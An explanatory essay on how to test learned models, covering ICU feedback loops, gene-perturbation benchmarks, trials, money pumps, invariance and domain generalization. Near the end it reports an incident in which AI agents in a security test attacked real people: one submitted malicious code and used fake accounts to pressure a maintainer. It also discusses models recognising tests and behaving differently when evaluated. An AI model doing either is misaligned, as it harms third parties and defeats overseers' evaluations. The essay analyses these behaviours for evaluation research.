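If doctors withhold a treatment because a model predicts that patients will die, there may eventually be no treated patients whose outcomes could show that the prediction is out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted survival below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO improves enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on them.

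### Predicting the effects of changing a gene

Doctors can rarely see how the same patient would have responded to a different treatment. Cell biologists come much closer, because they can turn a gene up or down in some cells and compare them with untouched cells of the same line. They call this change a perturbation and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Nobody can test every gene and combination in every kind of cell, so researchers would like learned models to predict the effects of untested perturbations.

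Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested how well seven deep learning models predict the effects of gene perturbations. Five of them, including scGPT and scFoundation, were foundation models trained on large collections of single-cell data. The developers of scGPT and scFoundation had reported that their models could predict these effects.

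Other researchers had made 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes more active in a line of leukaemia cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits and compared the models with two formulas that use no data about pairs. One always predicts no change. The other, the additive formula, adds up the effects of the two genes. If one gene raises a third gene's activity by 1 on a logarithmic scale and the other raises it by 0.5, the formula predicts a rise of 1.5. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the additive formula.

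The additive formula cannot find interactions, the cases where two effects do not simply add up. The researchers identified 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene. The deep models could have improved on the additive formula here, but none found interactions better than the formula that predicts no change, which flags an interaction wherever the additive prediction is large.

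In another test, the models had to predict the effects of perturbing single genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None of them consistently beat a linear formula, or even the average effect of the training perturbations. A linear formula trained on perturbations in a different cell line consistently beat all the others, while pretraining on ordinary cell data helped only slightly. One would expect this difference if predicting the effect of an intervention is a different problem from predicting from observations, although the perturbation data also resembled the test data in other ways.

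Replies to this study have focused on how it measured success. Predicting the average effect scores respectably on the usual error measures, but the prediction is the same for every gene, so it cannot help anyone choose which gene to try next. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 metrics could tell good predictions from bad ones on 14 datasets. Mean squared error and a popular correlation measure often failed. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear formulas, and sometimes the additive one.

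This objection is fair, but it doesn't favor every model over the average. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that for most measured genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other models did not vary across perturbations, which is the same defect the average has. When the *Systema* framework was tested on ten datasets, simple averages also did about as well as established methods.

Metrics can also overstate how good a model is. Many perturbations set off a common response in the cell, and *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can score highly by predicting only this response and nothing specific to the gene. Shuffling the predicted values among the genes did not change two of the metrics tested. The paper also compared six simple predictors with the training average at predicting whether the 100 most affected genes would go up or down. The best predictor gained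 2.3 percentage points on one dataset. There was no gain on a second dataset, and the result on a third was too uncertain to show whether there was one.

The information a model receives seems to matter more than its design. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 600 models. On the data about pairs of genes, it found little benefit from foundation models, as others had. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some ways of representing genes did far better than others, and the ten best all drew on existing knowledge, such as maps of which proteins interact. In one cell line, the best representation closed 77% of the gap between the training average and the limit set by experimental error. A very simple method turned this representation into predictions by averaging the known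 effects of the most similar genes. Several more elaborate prediction methods did no better, but a method that combined several foundation models gave the best results of all.

Work from November 2026 does not settle whether deep models outperform simpler methods. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a deep model that led four other trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons across three cell lines, but led in only 5 of 12 when simple baselines were included. It was better than all the other models and baselines at telling perturbations apart. In one of the cell lines, however, all five deep models had at least ten times as much error in predicting gene activity levels as a baseline that used the average unperturbed cell. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) report in *How Far Can Linear Go?* that, on new cell lines, their linear model outperforms existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge. They also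 cite a benchmark in which models built to predict the effects of a perturbation did little better than chance at identifying which perturbation had produced a given cell.

An open contest run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation, ran into the same difficulties. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. LaPierre recalls in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that one leading entry was named "Leaderboard Hacker", and that a simple statistical method placed 38th overall but first on correlation. The 2026 contest is closer to how a biologist would want to use such a model. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), it provides no training set and asks entrants to predict the effects of reducing the activity of genes in six cell lines for which the models have had no perturbation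 data.

### Trials and past decisions

The most direct way to test a model's advice is to follow it in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. Any difference in results must then come from the recommended action or from chance, and the effect of chance shrinks as the trial grows.

The required size of the trial depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suppose chance moves a greenhouse's harvest by about 2.5 kilograms either way. If more heating adds 6 kilograms, a handful of greenhouses in each group is usually enough to detect it. If it adds 1 kilogram, the trial needs about 100 in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. To detect a drop in pneumonia deaths from 11% to 10%, a hospital would need nearly 15,000 patients in each group.

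Trials also differ in whether they test a recommended action or the effect of giving people access to the model. Turning up the heating in randomly chosen greenhouses tests whether heating has the effect the model predicts. It doesn't show whether growers who have the model get better harvests, since they may ignore it or trust it too much. Testing that requires randomising access to the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising by caregiver rather than by patient, in a cluster randomised trial. This stops a doctor who has seen the model's advice for one patient from applying what they learned to the next patient in the comparison group.

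Randomising care itself is often unethical, as Caruana and colleagues point out. Nobody would send asthma patients home by lottery to find out how many die. The alternative is to estimate from past decisions what would have happened under the model's advice. The usual tool is importance weighting. Let $x_i$ be the situation in case $i$, $a_i$ the action someone took and $r_i$ the result. Let $b(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the past decision-makers chose action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ the probability that the model would. The estimated average result of following the model is

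$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{b(a_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

If the model would take an action twice as often as people did, each past case of that action counts double. If the probabilities are right, the estimate is correct on average.

This estimate can still be far off in any one case. Suppose a growers' cooperative set the heating in 100 greenhouses by lottery, with a 2% chance of 12 kilowatts and a 98% chance of 10. The model recommends 12 for all of them, which would yield 76 kilograms each. Every greenhouse that drew 12 gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and the rest get zero. If exactly two drew 12, the estimate is $(50 \times 76 + 50 \times 76)/100 = 76$ kilograms, which is correct. If one did, the estimate is 38, and if three did, it is 114. Two is the most likely number, but it comes up only 27% of the time. There is also a 13% chance that none drew 12,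 which makes the estimate zero. The typical error is 53 kilograms. It would be under 8 if the lottery had given each setting a 50% chance.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ removes these absurd totals, but the estimate still depends on two or three greenhouses. The problem is worse for long plans, because the weights multiply. If a model's plan has ten decisions in a row, and people made the same choice as the model half the time at each step, only about one past case in 1,024 followed the whole plan.

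Weighting also fails when $b$ is zero, because the records then contain no evidence about the action. If doctors always sent asthma patients to intensive care, no weighting can show what would have happened to them at home. Where the action wasn't chosen by lottery, $b$ has to be estimated from the records, which may leave out the reason for the choice. If the grower turned up the heating when the plants looked vigorous and never wrote that down, the weighted estimate will wrongly include their vigour in the effect of the heating. These estimates are most useful for discarding bad advice before a trial and for assessing advice that differs only a little from what people already do.

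### How far drug testing is a good pattern

New drugs go through trials in stages, from small safety studies to large randomised comparisons, and regulators keep watching for harm after approval. A learned model could follow a similar path. It might begin with a silent run, in which nobody follows the model's advice and experts review the cases where it differs from current practice. A silent run of the pneumonia model would have listed asthma patients to send home, and a doctor would probably have objected. But a silent run cannot reveal a self-fulfilling prediction, because a prediction cannot affect outcomes if nobody acts on it. The next stage would be a small trial with a rule for stopping early, in which a person approves every action. A full randomised trial would follow.

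In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known argument for comparing learned models to drugs. Doctors are justified in prescribing many drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Learned models also rest on associations, with little theory, and are hard to interpret, so trials should be able to justify relying on them too.

Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, think the argument is hasty. Experience has shown that trials work for drugs even though drugs are poorly understood, but that experience does not automatically carry over to software. They prefer to treat the comparison as a source of research strategies. This seems better, since models lack several features that make drug trials informative. A pill's chemistry stays the same after approval, but developers may update a model every few months,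 and strictly speaking the trial tested only the old version. A model may also depend on a quirk of the scanner or the hospital's record-keeping that would make no difference to a drug.

In other respects models are easier to test. Software can assign cases at random and record every piece of advice, and it can be switched off in seconds. One of the largest examples is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Ratti and Zuchowski describe at an early stage. It compared two human readers with a reader supported by AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results, which cover about 106,000 women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not produce more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference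 could be due to chance. A test on stored scans could not have measured this difference, because it depends on what happened to the women after somebody acted on the reading.

### Whether a model's choices fit together

Trials are slow, and for some recommendations nobody agrees on what result to measure. Testers can still check whether a model's choices are consistent, much as they check its probabilities for incoherence. The main requirement is transitivity: a model that chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C.

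Suppose a program advises the grower to switch from steady heating to night heating, from night heating to morning heating, and from morning heating back to steady. Each switch costs 20 euros. A grower who follows the advice ends up where they started, 60 euros poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and they use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational:

1. An agent prefers night to steady heating, morning to night, and steady to morning.
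2. An agent that prefers one thing to another will pay some small amount to exchange them.
3. It will accept every such exchange when someone offers it.
4. So a trader can lead it round the circle and back to its starting point with less money.
5. Preferences that allow this are irrational.

The third premise has drawn the most criticism, because an agent that looks ahead can refuse a trade. If it knows that three offers are coming, it can work out that it would pay to switch from morning heating back to steady. When it holds night heating and someone offers morning, it is therefore really choosing between night and steady. It prefers night, so it refuses, having paid once for something it wanted. Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2000 with a pump that works even on an agent with foresight, provided the trader keeps coming back after a refusal. Critics of the last premise argue that few people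 ever meet such a trader, and that being exploitable in theory is a weak reason to call someone irrational.

The money pump argument matters when the question is what a model values. It isn't needed for advice with a measurable goal such as profit, where a circle already means that at least one answer is wrong, as with the rankings of tomato varieties.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this in language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words. It then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average and some random variation. Larger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with 25% for random choices. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives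 for one Japanese life.

That exchange rate is less solid than the coherence. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving $N$ lives follows a curve of the form $U(N) = a\ln N + b$. If two countries have the same $a$ but different values of $b$, one life in the favoured country is worth

$$N = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

lives in the other. A model that pays little attention to the number of lives has a small $a$, and a slight lean towards one country then turns into an enormous exchange rate. With the same lean and half the $a$, ten lives would become a hundred.

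A model's answers also depend on the format of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, criticised conclusions drawn from forced choices. When they let GPT-4o give a neutral answer about lives in different countries, it mostly did. Forced choices may still reveal a real leaning, which could matter if a model ever had to choose. But a leaning that disappears when the model can decline to choose is a poor guide to what it would do as an agent, and answers to hypothetical questions may differ from actions anyway.

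Transitivity is also easy to satisfy. A program that ranks outcomes with longer descriptions higher has no cycles in its rankings, apart from ties. Another program could rank home above a hospital ward, and a ward above intensive care, for every pneumonia patient with asthma, and its rankings would have no cycles either. No trader could make money from this second program, but on the figures above it would raise its patients' risk of dying from 5% to 25%.

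## Stability across the range of conditions

A trial of stronger heating in June shows what stronger heating does in June. The tomato grower can rely on the result in December only if heating and harvest are still related in the same way. A relation is invariant over a set of conditions if it stays the same in all of them. In symbols, the relation between an outcome $Y$ and some inputs $X_S$ is invariant over the set $\mathcal{E}$ if

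$$P_e(Y \mid X_S) = P_f(Y \mid X_S) \quad \text{for all conditions } e, f \text{ in } \mathcal{E}$$

The inputs may vary between conditions, as the heating does between seasons. A relation that is invariant over spring and summer may change in winter, so a claim of invariance has to list the conditions it covers.

### A stable slope and an unstable one

Suppose the grower wants to forecast the weight of ripe tomatoes, $Y$, from two inputs. One is the warmth of the greenhouse, $X_1$, which affects the crop. The other is a camera's estimate of the ripe fruit on the vines, $X_2$, which the crop affects. If we measure each quantity as a departure from its average, in suitable units, the relations might be

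$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2$$

Here $X_1$, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent. $X_1$ and $\varepsilon_1$ each have variance 1, so $Y$ has variance 2. The camera's error, $\varepsilon_2$, has variance 2 in bright summer light and 6 in dim winter light.

The best straight-line forecast from a single input has a slope equal to the covariance of that input with $Y$, divided by the input's variance. For warmth this is $1/1 = 1$ in both seasons. For the camera it is

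$$\frac{2}{2+2} = 0.5 \ \text{ in summer}, \qquad \frac{2}{2+6} = 0.25 \ \text{ in winter}$$

The tomatoes grow just as before, but a forecast fitted to the camera's summer readings will respond twice as strongly as it should to the winter ones.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this difference to search for causes. Their method needs data from several conditions and works as follows:

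1. List every subset of the candidate inputs, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the same slopes and the same spread of leftover errors fit the data from every condition. Discard the subset if the data reject this at the 5% level.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

The table shows the results for the greenhouse when data is plentiful. The last column adds a third condition, summer weeks in which the grower raised the warmth by one unit.

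| Inputs in the subset | Summer and winter | With the warmer weeks added |
|---|---|---|
| None | passes | fails |
| Warmth | passes | passes |
| Camera | fails | fails |
| Warmth and camera | fails | fails |

With data from only summer and winter, the method reports no causes. It reports only inputs that belong to every subset that passes, and the empty subset passes because the harvest has the same distribution in both seasons. The warmer weeks raise the harvest, so adding them eliminates the empty subset and leaves warmth as the reported cause. The subset with both inputs fails because the camera's weight in the best forecast is 1/3 in summer and 1/7 in winter.

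If the method's assumptions hold, there is at least a 95% chance that every input it reports is a true cause. This is because the set of true causes survives the second step at least 95% of the time, and when it does, it contains every input the method reports. The method assumes that no condition changes the outcome directly, as a tomato disease would. The basic version also assumes that no hidden quantity influences both the outcome and the inputs. The method doesn't require knowing which inputs each condition changed.

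With data from only one condition, the empty subset always passes and the method yields no conclusion. Peters and colleagues show that a tester can sometimes split such data into artificial conditions, using a variable that the outcome does not affect. For example, the grower could split the records by outdoor temperature, but not by harvest. The number of subsets is also a practical problem, since 20 candidate inputs give more than a million.

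The grower can also run the second step on a sealed program, using only the program's forecast as input. A program fitted to the summer data would forecast $\tfrac23 X_1 + \tfrac13 X_2$. Each extra unit of forecast goes with one extra unit of harvest in summer, but only 0.75 in winter. From this drop, the grower can tell that something the program relies on has changed, even if nobody knows that it uses a camera.

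### When an unstable input is still worth using

The average squared errors of the two forecasts suggest that the grower should keep the camera. A forecast from warmth alone has an error of 1 whatever the light. The summer program, which uses both inputs, has an error of $(4 + v)/9$, where $v$ is the variance of the camera's error.

| Variance of the camera's error | Warmth only | Both inputs, summer weights |
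|---|---|---|
| 2 (summer) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 (winter) | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The program with the unstable input is less accurate than the one without it only when the variance is more than two and a half times its summer value. For any smaller change, the grower would do better to keep using the drifting relation. An invariant forecast protects against large changes but is somewhat less accurate when changes are small.

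### Methods built for new domains

Machine learning researchers call the data from one setting a domain, and they have developed many methods for training models to work in new domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for example, looks for internal features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other such methods with ordinary training, which minimises the error over all the training data.

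"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" used seven collections of images, each divided into domains. In one collection, the domains are photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The study trained networks on all but one domain and tested them on the one left out. It tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

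They also tried three ways of choosing among the 20 settings: using spare data from the training domains, holding out one training domain at a time, and using data from the hidden domain itself. The last is a form of cheating, which they included to find out the best the methods could do. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the hidden domains. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits in red or green, and the link between colour and label differs from domain to domain.

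| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, average | IRM, average | Best special method, average | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare data from training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One training domain held out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Hidden domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No special method beat the average of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. On Colored MNIST, IRM did far better than ordinary training, but only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the hidden domain. Some of the IRM networks had apparently learned to rely less on colour, but the researchers had no good way to identify them from the training domains alone. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that each method assumes a different kind of invariance and that nobody can test the assumption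 in advance.

Invariance across the training domains doesn't guarantee invariance elsewhere. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) found that many methods produced internal representations that were invariant across the training domains but not in unseen ones. Invariance also doesn't ensure accuracy, since a network that gives every image the same answer is perfectly invariant. In other cases the paper examined, the invariance did extend to unseen domains, but the representations got worse there, which limited accuracy.

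Yu (2024) has since criticized some of the evaluation method in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, recommending tests on several hidden domains at once and against starting from networks already trained on labelled images, since a "new" domain may not be very new to such a network. But the main finding has held up. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, still describe ordinary training as frequently better than invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the training domains usually don't reveal which inputs are invariant, and that these inputs may predict poorly even when they are known.

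### Do causes predict better in new places?

If the methods have trouble finding causes, experts could select them by hand. Nastl and Hardt tried this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income, diabetes or hospital readmission. They used existing research to sort the inputs for each task. An input counted as "causal" if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the outcome was unlikely to affect it. A broader "arguably causal" set also included inputs that plausibly affected the outcome or where causation might run both ways.

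For diabetes, 4 of the 25 inputs were causal, including education and past smoking. Another 13 were arguably causal. Obesity was in this group because it contributes to diabetes, but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. Six others were effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure. The researchers trained 42,000 models for the main results and tested each in its own domain and in a new one.

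In all 16 tasks, models that used every input had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the original domain and the new one. In 7 tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less in the new domain than that of models that used only causal inputs. The causal model had the smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because it predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. In the five tasks where some inputs were clearly effects of the outcome, adding those inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

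Invariant causal prediction did not help either. Nastl and Hardt ran it on six tasks and it reported causes in only one.

This is strong evidence against choosing inputs just because they are causes, but the comparison was lopsided in some tasks. In the two tasks based on intensive care records, only 5 of the 7,491 inputs counted as causal. In case they had misclassified some inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, adding or removing single inputs and trying 500 random subsets per task. Almost none did significantly better than the models that used all the inputs. The exceptions came from one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill that the question tested, even though that skill is surely a cause of the result.

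Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the experiment did not meet the conditions under which causal inputs should predict better. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many of the supposedly causal inputs had the least stable relation to the outcome. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. Either the inputs were not direct causes or hidden factors affected the relation. Many of the other inputs hardly shifted, so models could safely use them.

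In one simulation, an outcome depended on one cause and several other inputs. A model with all the inputs predicted better than a model with only the cause when the other inputs kept their relation to the outcome in the new domain, but worse when that relation reversed.

Machlanski and colleagues are probably right about why the causal models performed worse, and Nastl and Hardt agree that their own results do not contradict the theory. But Machlanski and colleagues use data from the new domain to show which inputs had shifted, and a developer who has to choose inputs beforehand does not have that data. Causal relations can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller school classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California.

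The choice of benchmark also matters. On many popular benchmarks, models that do better in the original domain also do better in the new one, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the pattern disappears when a shift exposes a model's reliance on unstable shortcuts. Most of the leading datasets it examines still show the pattern, which suggests that they cannot test for such shortcuts. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* finds that a benchmark is revealing when its non-causal relations reverse or become much noisier in the new domain.

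An average over a whole test set can also hide failures under new conditions. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for images on which models with higher accuracy in the original domain did worse. They found coherent groups of such images, sometimes making up more than half of a test set. Groups this large are hard to dismiss, even though a search for bad cases will always find some.

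A few labelled cases from the new condition can be enough to choose between forecasts. Kostin and colleagues studied how many cases are needed to pick the best of several candidates, each based on a different guess about which inputs are invariant. For straight-line forecasts, the number is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in average squared error between the best candidate and its rivals. No procedure can do fundamentally better, and simply comparing scores on the labelled cases may take a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. In the greenhouse, $\Delta$ is 0.11 when the camera's error has a variance of 6, and half that when the variance is 5.5. Detecting the smaller gap would take twice as many weighed harvests with the best procedure and perhaps four times as many with the simple one, though choosing the wrong forecast adds little error when the gap is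 small.

### Equal scores, different models

Suppose one developer builds a forecast from warmth alone and another from the camera alone. In summer both have an average squared error of exactly 1, so summer test scores cannot distinguish them. In winter the warmth forecast still has an error of 1, but the camera forecast has an error of 2, which is no better than forecasting an average harvest every week.

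Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. The training data and test scores do not determine which of many models a developer ends up with, and models with equal scores can behave differently in new conditions. This makes retraining risky. If a new version of the warmth forecast happens to rely on the camera, the summer score will not change, but the old version's good winter record will no longer be evidence of how the forecast performs in winter. The developer therefore has to repeat the winter tests after each retraining.

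Comparing the two forecasts gives a warning without any labels. Even in summer, the average squared difference between them is 1, as large as the error of either one. In winter it rises to 2.

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, draws a stronger conclusion for models whose outputs people treat as measurements. Thermometers may use mercury or electrical resistance, but we accept that they measure the same thing because they agree, apart from noise and calibration. By the same standard, a learned quantity is stable if every model that the training procedure could legitimately have produced gives the same reading, up to a change of scale, wherever the quantity itself keeps its meaning. The argument then runs:

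1. A learned model measures a well-defined quantity only if the legitimate alternatives agree with it.
2. Accuracy, calibration and robustness tests examine one trained model at a time.
3. A model can pass all of these tests while equally good alternatives disagree with it systematically.
4. So no test of a single trained model can show that it measures a stable quantity.

To support the third step, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer air temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors, and tested them on data from a later period. The models had similar errors and calibration, and noise in the inputs affected them to a similar degree. Yet the difference between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature.

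The first step seems too strong where someone can check the model directly. If a model matched a good thermometer in every season and place, it would be measuring temperature, however badly the other models did. Žliobaitė's framework rules out this conclusion because it counts disagreement as a failure of the whole procedure, never of one model. The temperature models also used different sensors, so their disagreement is weak evidence of what happens when a developer trains the same design twice on the same data.

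The argument is more convincing for a quantity like $Z$, which nobody can measure independently. The grower could retrain the greenhouse model several times and rescale the resulting $Z$s to match in June. If they still matched in December, $Z$ would be more than an accident of one training run, though all the versions could share a mistake. If they no longer matched, the grower could keep using the forecasts that came true but should stop treating $Z$ as a property of the greenhouse. Žliobaitė likewise accepts that an unstable model may be useful for prediction.

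### The test is also a condition

Tomatoes grow the same way whether or not someone is running a test. A language model may be able to tell the difference. Its behaviour carries over from tests to ordinary use only if, in the same situation, it acts the same way in both:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation, test}) = P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation, use})$$

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates how much test conditions can matter. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a routine test of hacking skills. AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

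The agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had deliberately turned off some of the safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. These conditions differ from ordinary use, so the rate of attacks in the test is a poor estimate of the rate outside it. The incident does show that the model was capable of such attacks and would sometimes carry them out.

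AISI later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but also said more often that they were in a test.

The improvement therefore has two possible explanations. The newer models may be less inclined to attack, or they may be better at recognising tests and behave well when they do. Let $q$ be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, $a$ its attack rate in those runs, and $b$ its rate in the others. The tester observes the overall rate

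$$r = qa + (1-q)\,b$$

If the model rarely mistakes real work for a test, $b$ is what matters for use. Since $a$ cannot be negative, $b$ is at most $r/(1-q)$.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model attacks in 40% of test runs and recognises the test in 10%, while a newer one attacks in 12% and recognises it in 70%. If all the attacks occur in runs where the model doesn't recognise the test, the attack rate in those runs, $b$, is 44% for the older model and 40% for the newer one. If recognition makes no difference, the newer model's $b$ is 12%. The results are therefore consistent with either a large improvement or almost none. More runs would not resolve this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of $r$, the attack rate across all test runs. For the same reason, 3,000 runs without an attack would support an upper bound of one in a thousand on the attack rate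 in tests, but not in use.

Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse than it would in real use, because it may see no harm in attacking a target it believes is imaginary. The replay is some evidence against this explanation for Mythos 5, since telling the model that the target was real made no difference. But the model may not have believed the testers.

Testers can count how often a model mentions a test, but a model may recognise one without mentioning it, so the true $q$ could be higher than the count. Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't is also unreliable, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A better method is to vary the realism of scenarios at random and measure how the attack rate changes. If the rate rises with realism, low rates in artificial tests are not reassuring. If it stays flat over a wide range, that is some evidence of invariance,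 although even the most realistic test may differ from real use in a way that only the model detects. Only records of the model's behaviour in real use avoid this problem, and they aren't available until people have started to depend on it.

### How to choose the conditions

Nobody can test a model in every condition. An operational profile lists the conditions that will be common, but those that would expose an unstable relation may be rare or missing from the profile.

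*OoD Bench Quantifying and Understanding Two Dimensions of Out of Distribution Generalization* (Ye, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift that tests should cover. In a diversity shift, the new data contain things that the training data lacked, such as sketches when the training images were photos. In a correlation shift, the same things appear but are correlated differently, as with the colours and digits in Colored MNIST. Merely collecting data from more places may add plenty of diversity without breaking the correlation a model relies on. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change many correlations at once.

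How the new setting relates to the old one also matters. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, imagine a model that predicts heart disease in patients at Manchester hospitals. Using it in all UK hospitals would extend it to a larger population that includes the original one, whereas using it for people who visit a family doctor would apply it to a separate population. Success in other hospitals would be weak evidence that the model works for family doctors' patients.

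A common design is to hold out one whole condition at a time. One study in the review by Ploddi and colleagues trained models on five healthcare databases, combined the models from four of them and tested the combination on the fifth. The combined models were better at ranking patients in the new database by risk, but their risk estimates were still poorly calibrated, which checking only the ranking would not have revealed.

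In such a design, the number of conditions limits the conclusion, however many cases each one contains. If a model does well in five hospitals drawn at random, the formula behind the $3/n$ rule gives

$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

so the model could still fail in as many as 45% of similar hospitals. A million patients from the same five hospitals would not lower this figure.

Testers should report results for the worst group as well as the average. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a tube and the model detects only the tube. It finds 80% of the cases overall but none of the 20 patients whom doctors have not yet treated,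 the only ones it could help.

The choice of measure can change which method looks best. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) introduced a training method that was competitive with others on average accuracy across domains but had the highest accuracy in the worst domain.

Chance affects a worst-group failure rate more than it affects an average. If a model's true failure rate is 10% in each of 20 groups, and a tester checks 50 cases per group, the worst observed rate will typically be about 18%. The tester should collect new cases from the worst group before concluding that the model has a problem there.

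Since some conditions will always be missing from the tests, a model in use also needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Weather models trained without the strongest hurricanes gave no sign that their forecasts for such storms were wrong, so the warning has to come from elsewhere. One approach compares how common an input $x$ is in use with how common it was in the development data:

$$r(x) = \frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{development}}(x)}$$

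A high ratio marks an input as unfamiliar. The grower can also use the ratio to estimate the winter error from summer weeks (importance weighting), provided that heating affects the harvest the same way in both seasons. There are no summer weeks at 20 kilowatts to weight, so the program should pass that decision to the grower.

Alarms of this kind miss many problems. If the grower sets one to go off when the camera's estimate is more than three summer standard deviations from its average, it will go off in about one summer week in 370 and one winter week in 30. The program will therefore make nearly all its winter forecasts without a warning. Comparing the spread of a whole season's readings would be more sensitive, but by the end of the season the grower would have acted on most of the forecasts.

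An alarm that monitors only the inputs cannot detect a change in how they affect the outcome. For example, 10 kilowatts of heating is as normal in December as in June, so it does not trigger the alarm in either month. If the short December days prevent the plants from using the warmth, the grower will discover this from the weight of the tomatoes.
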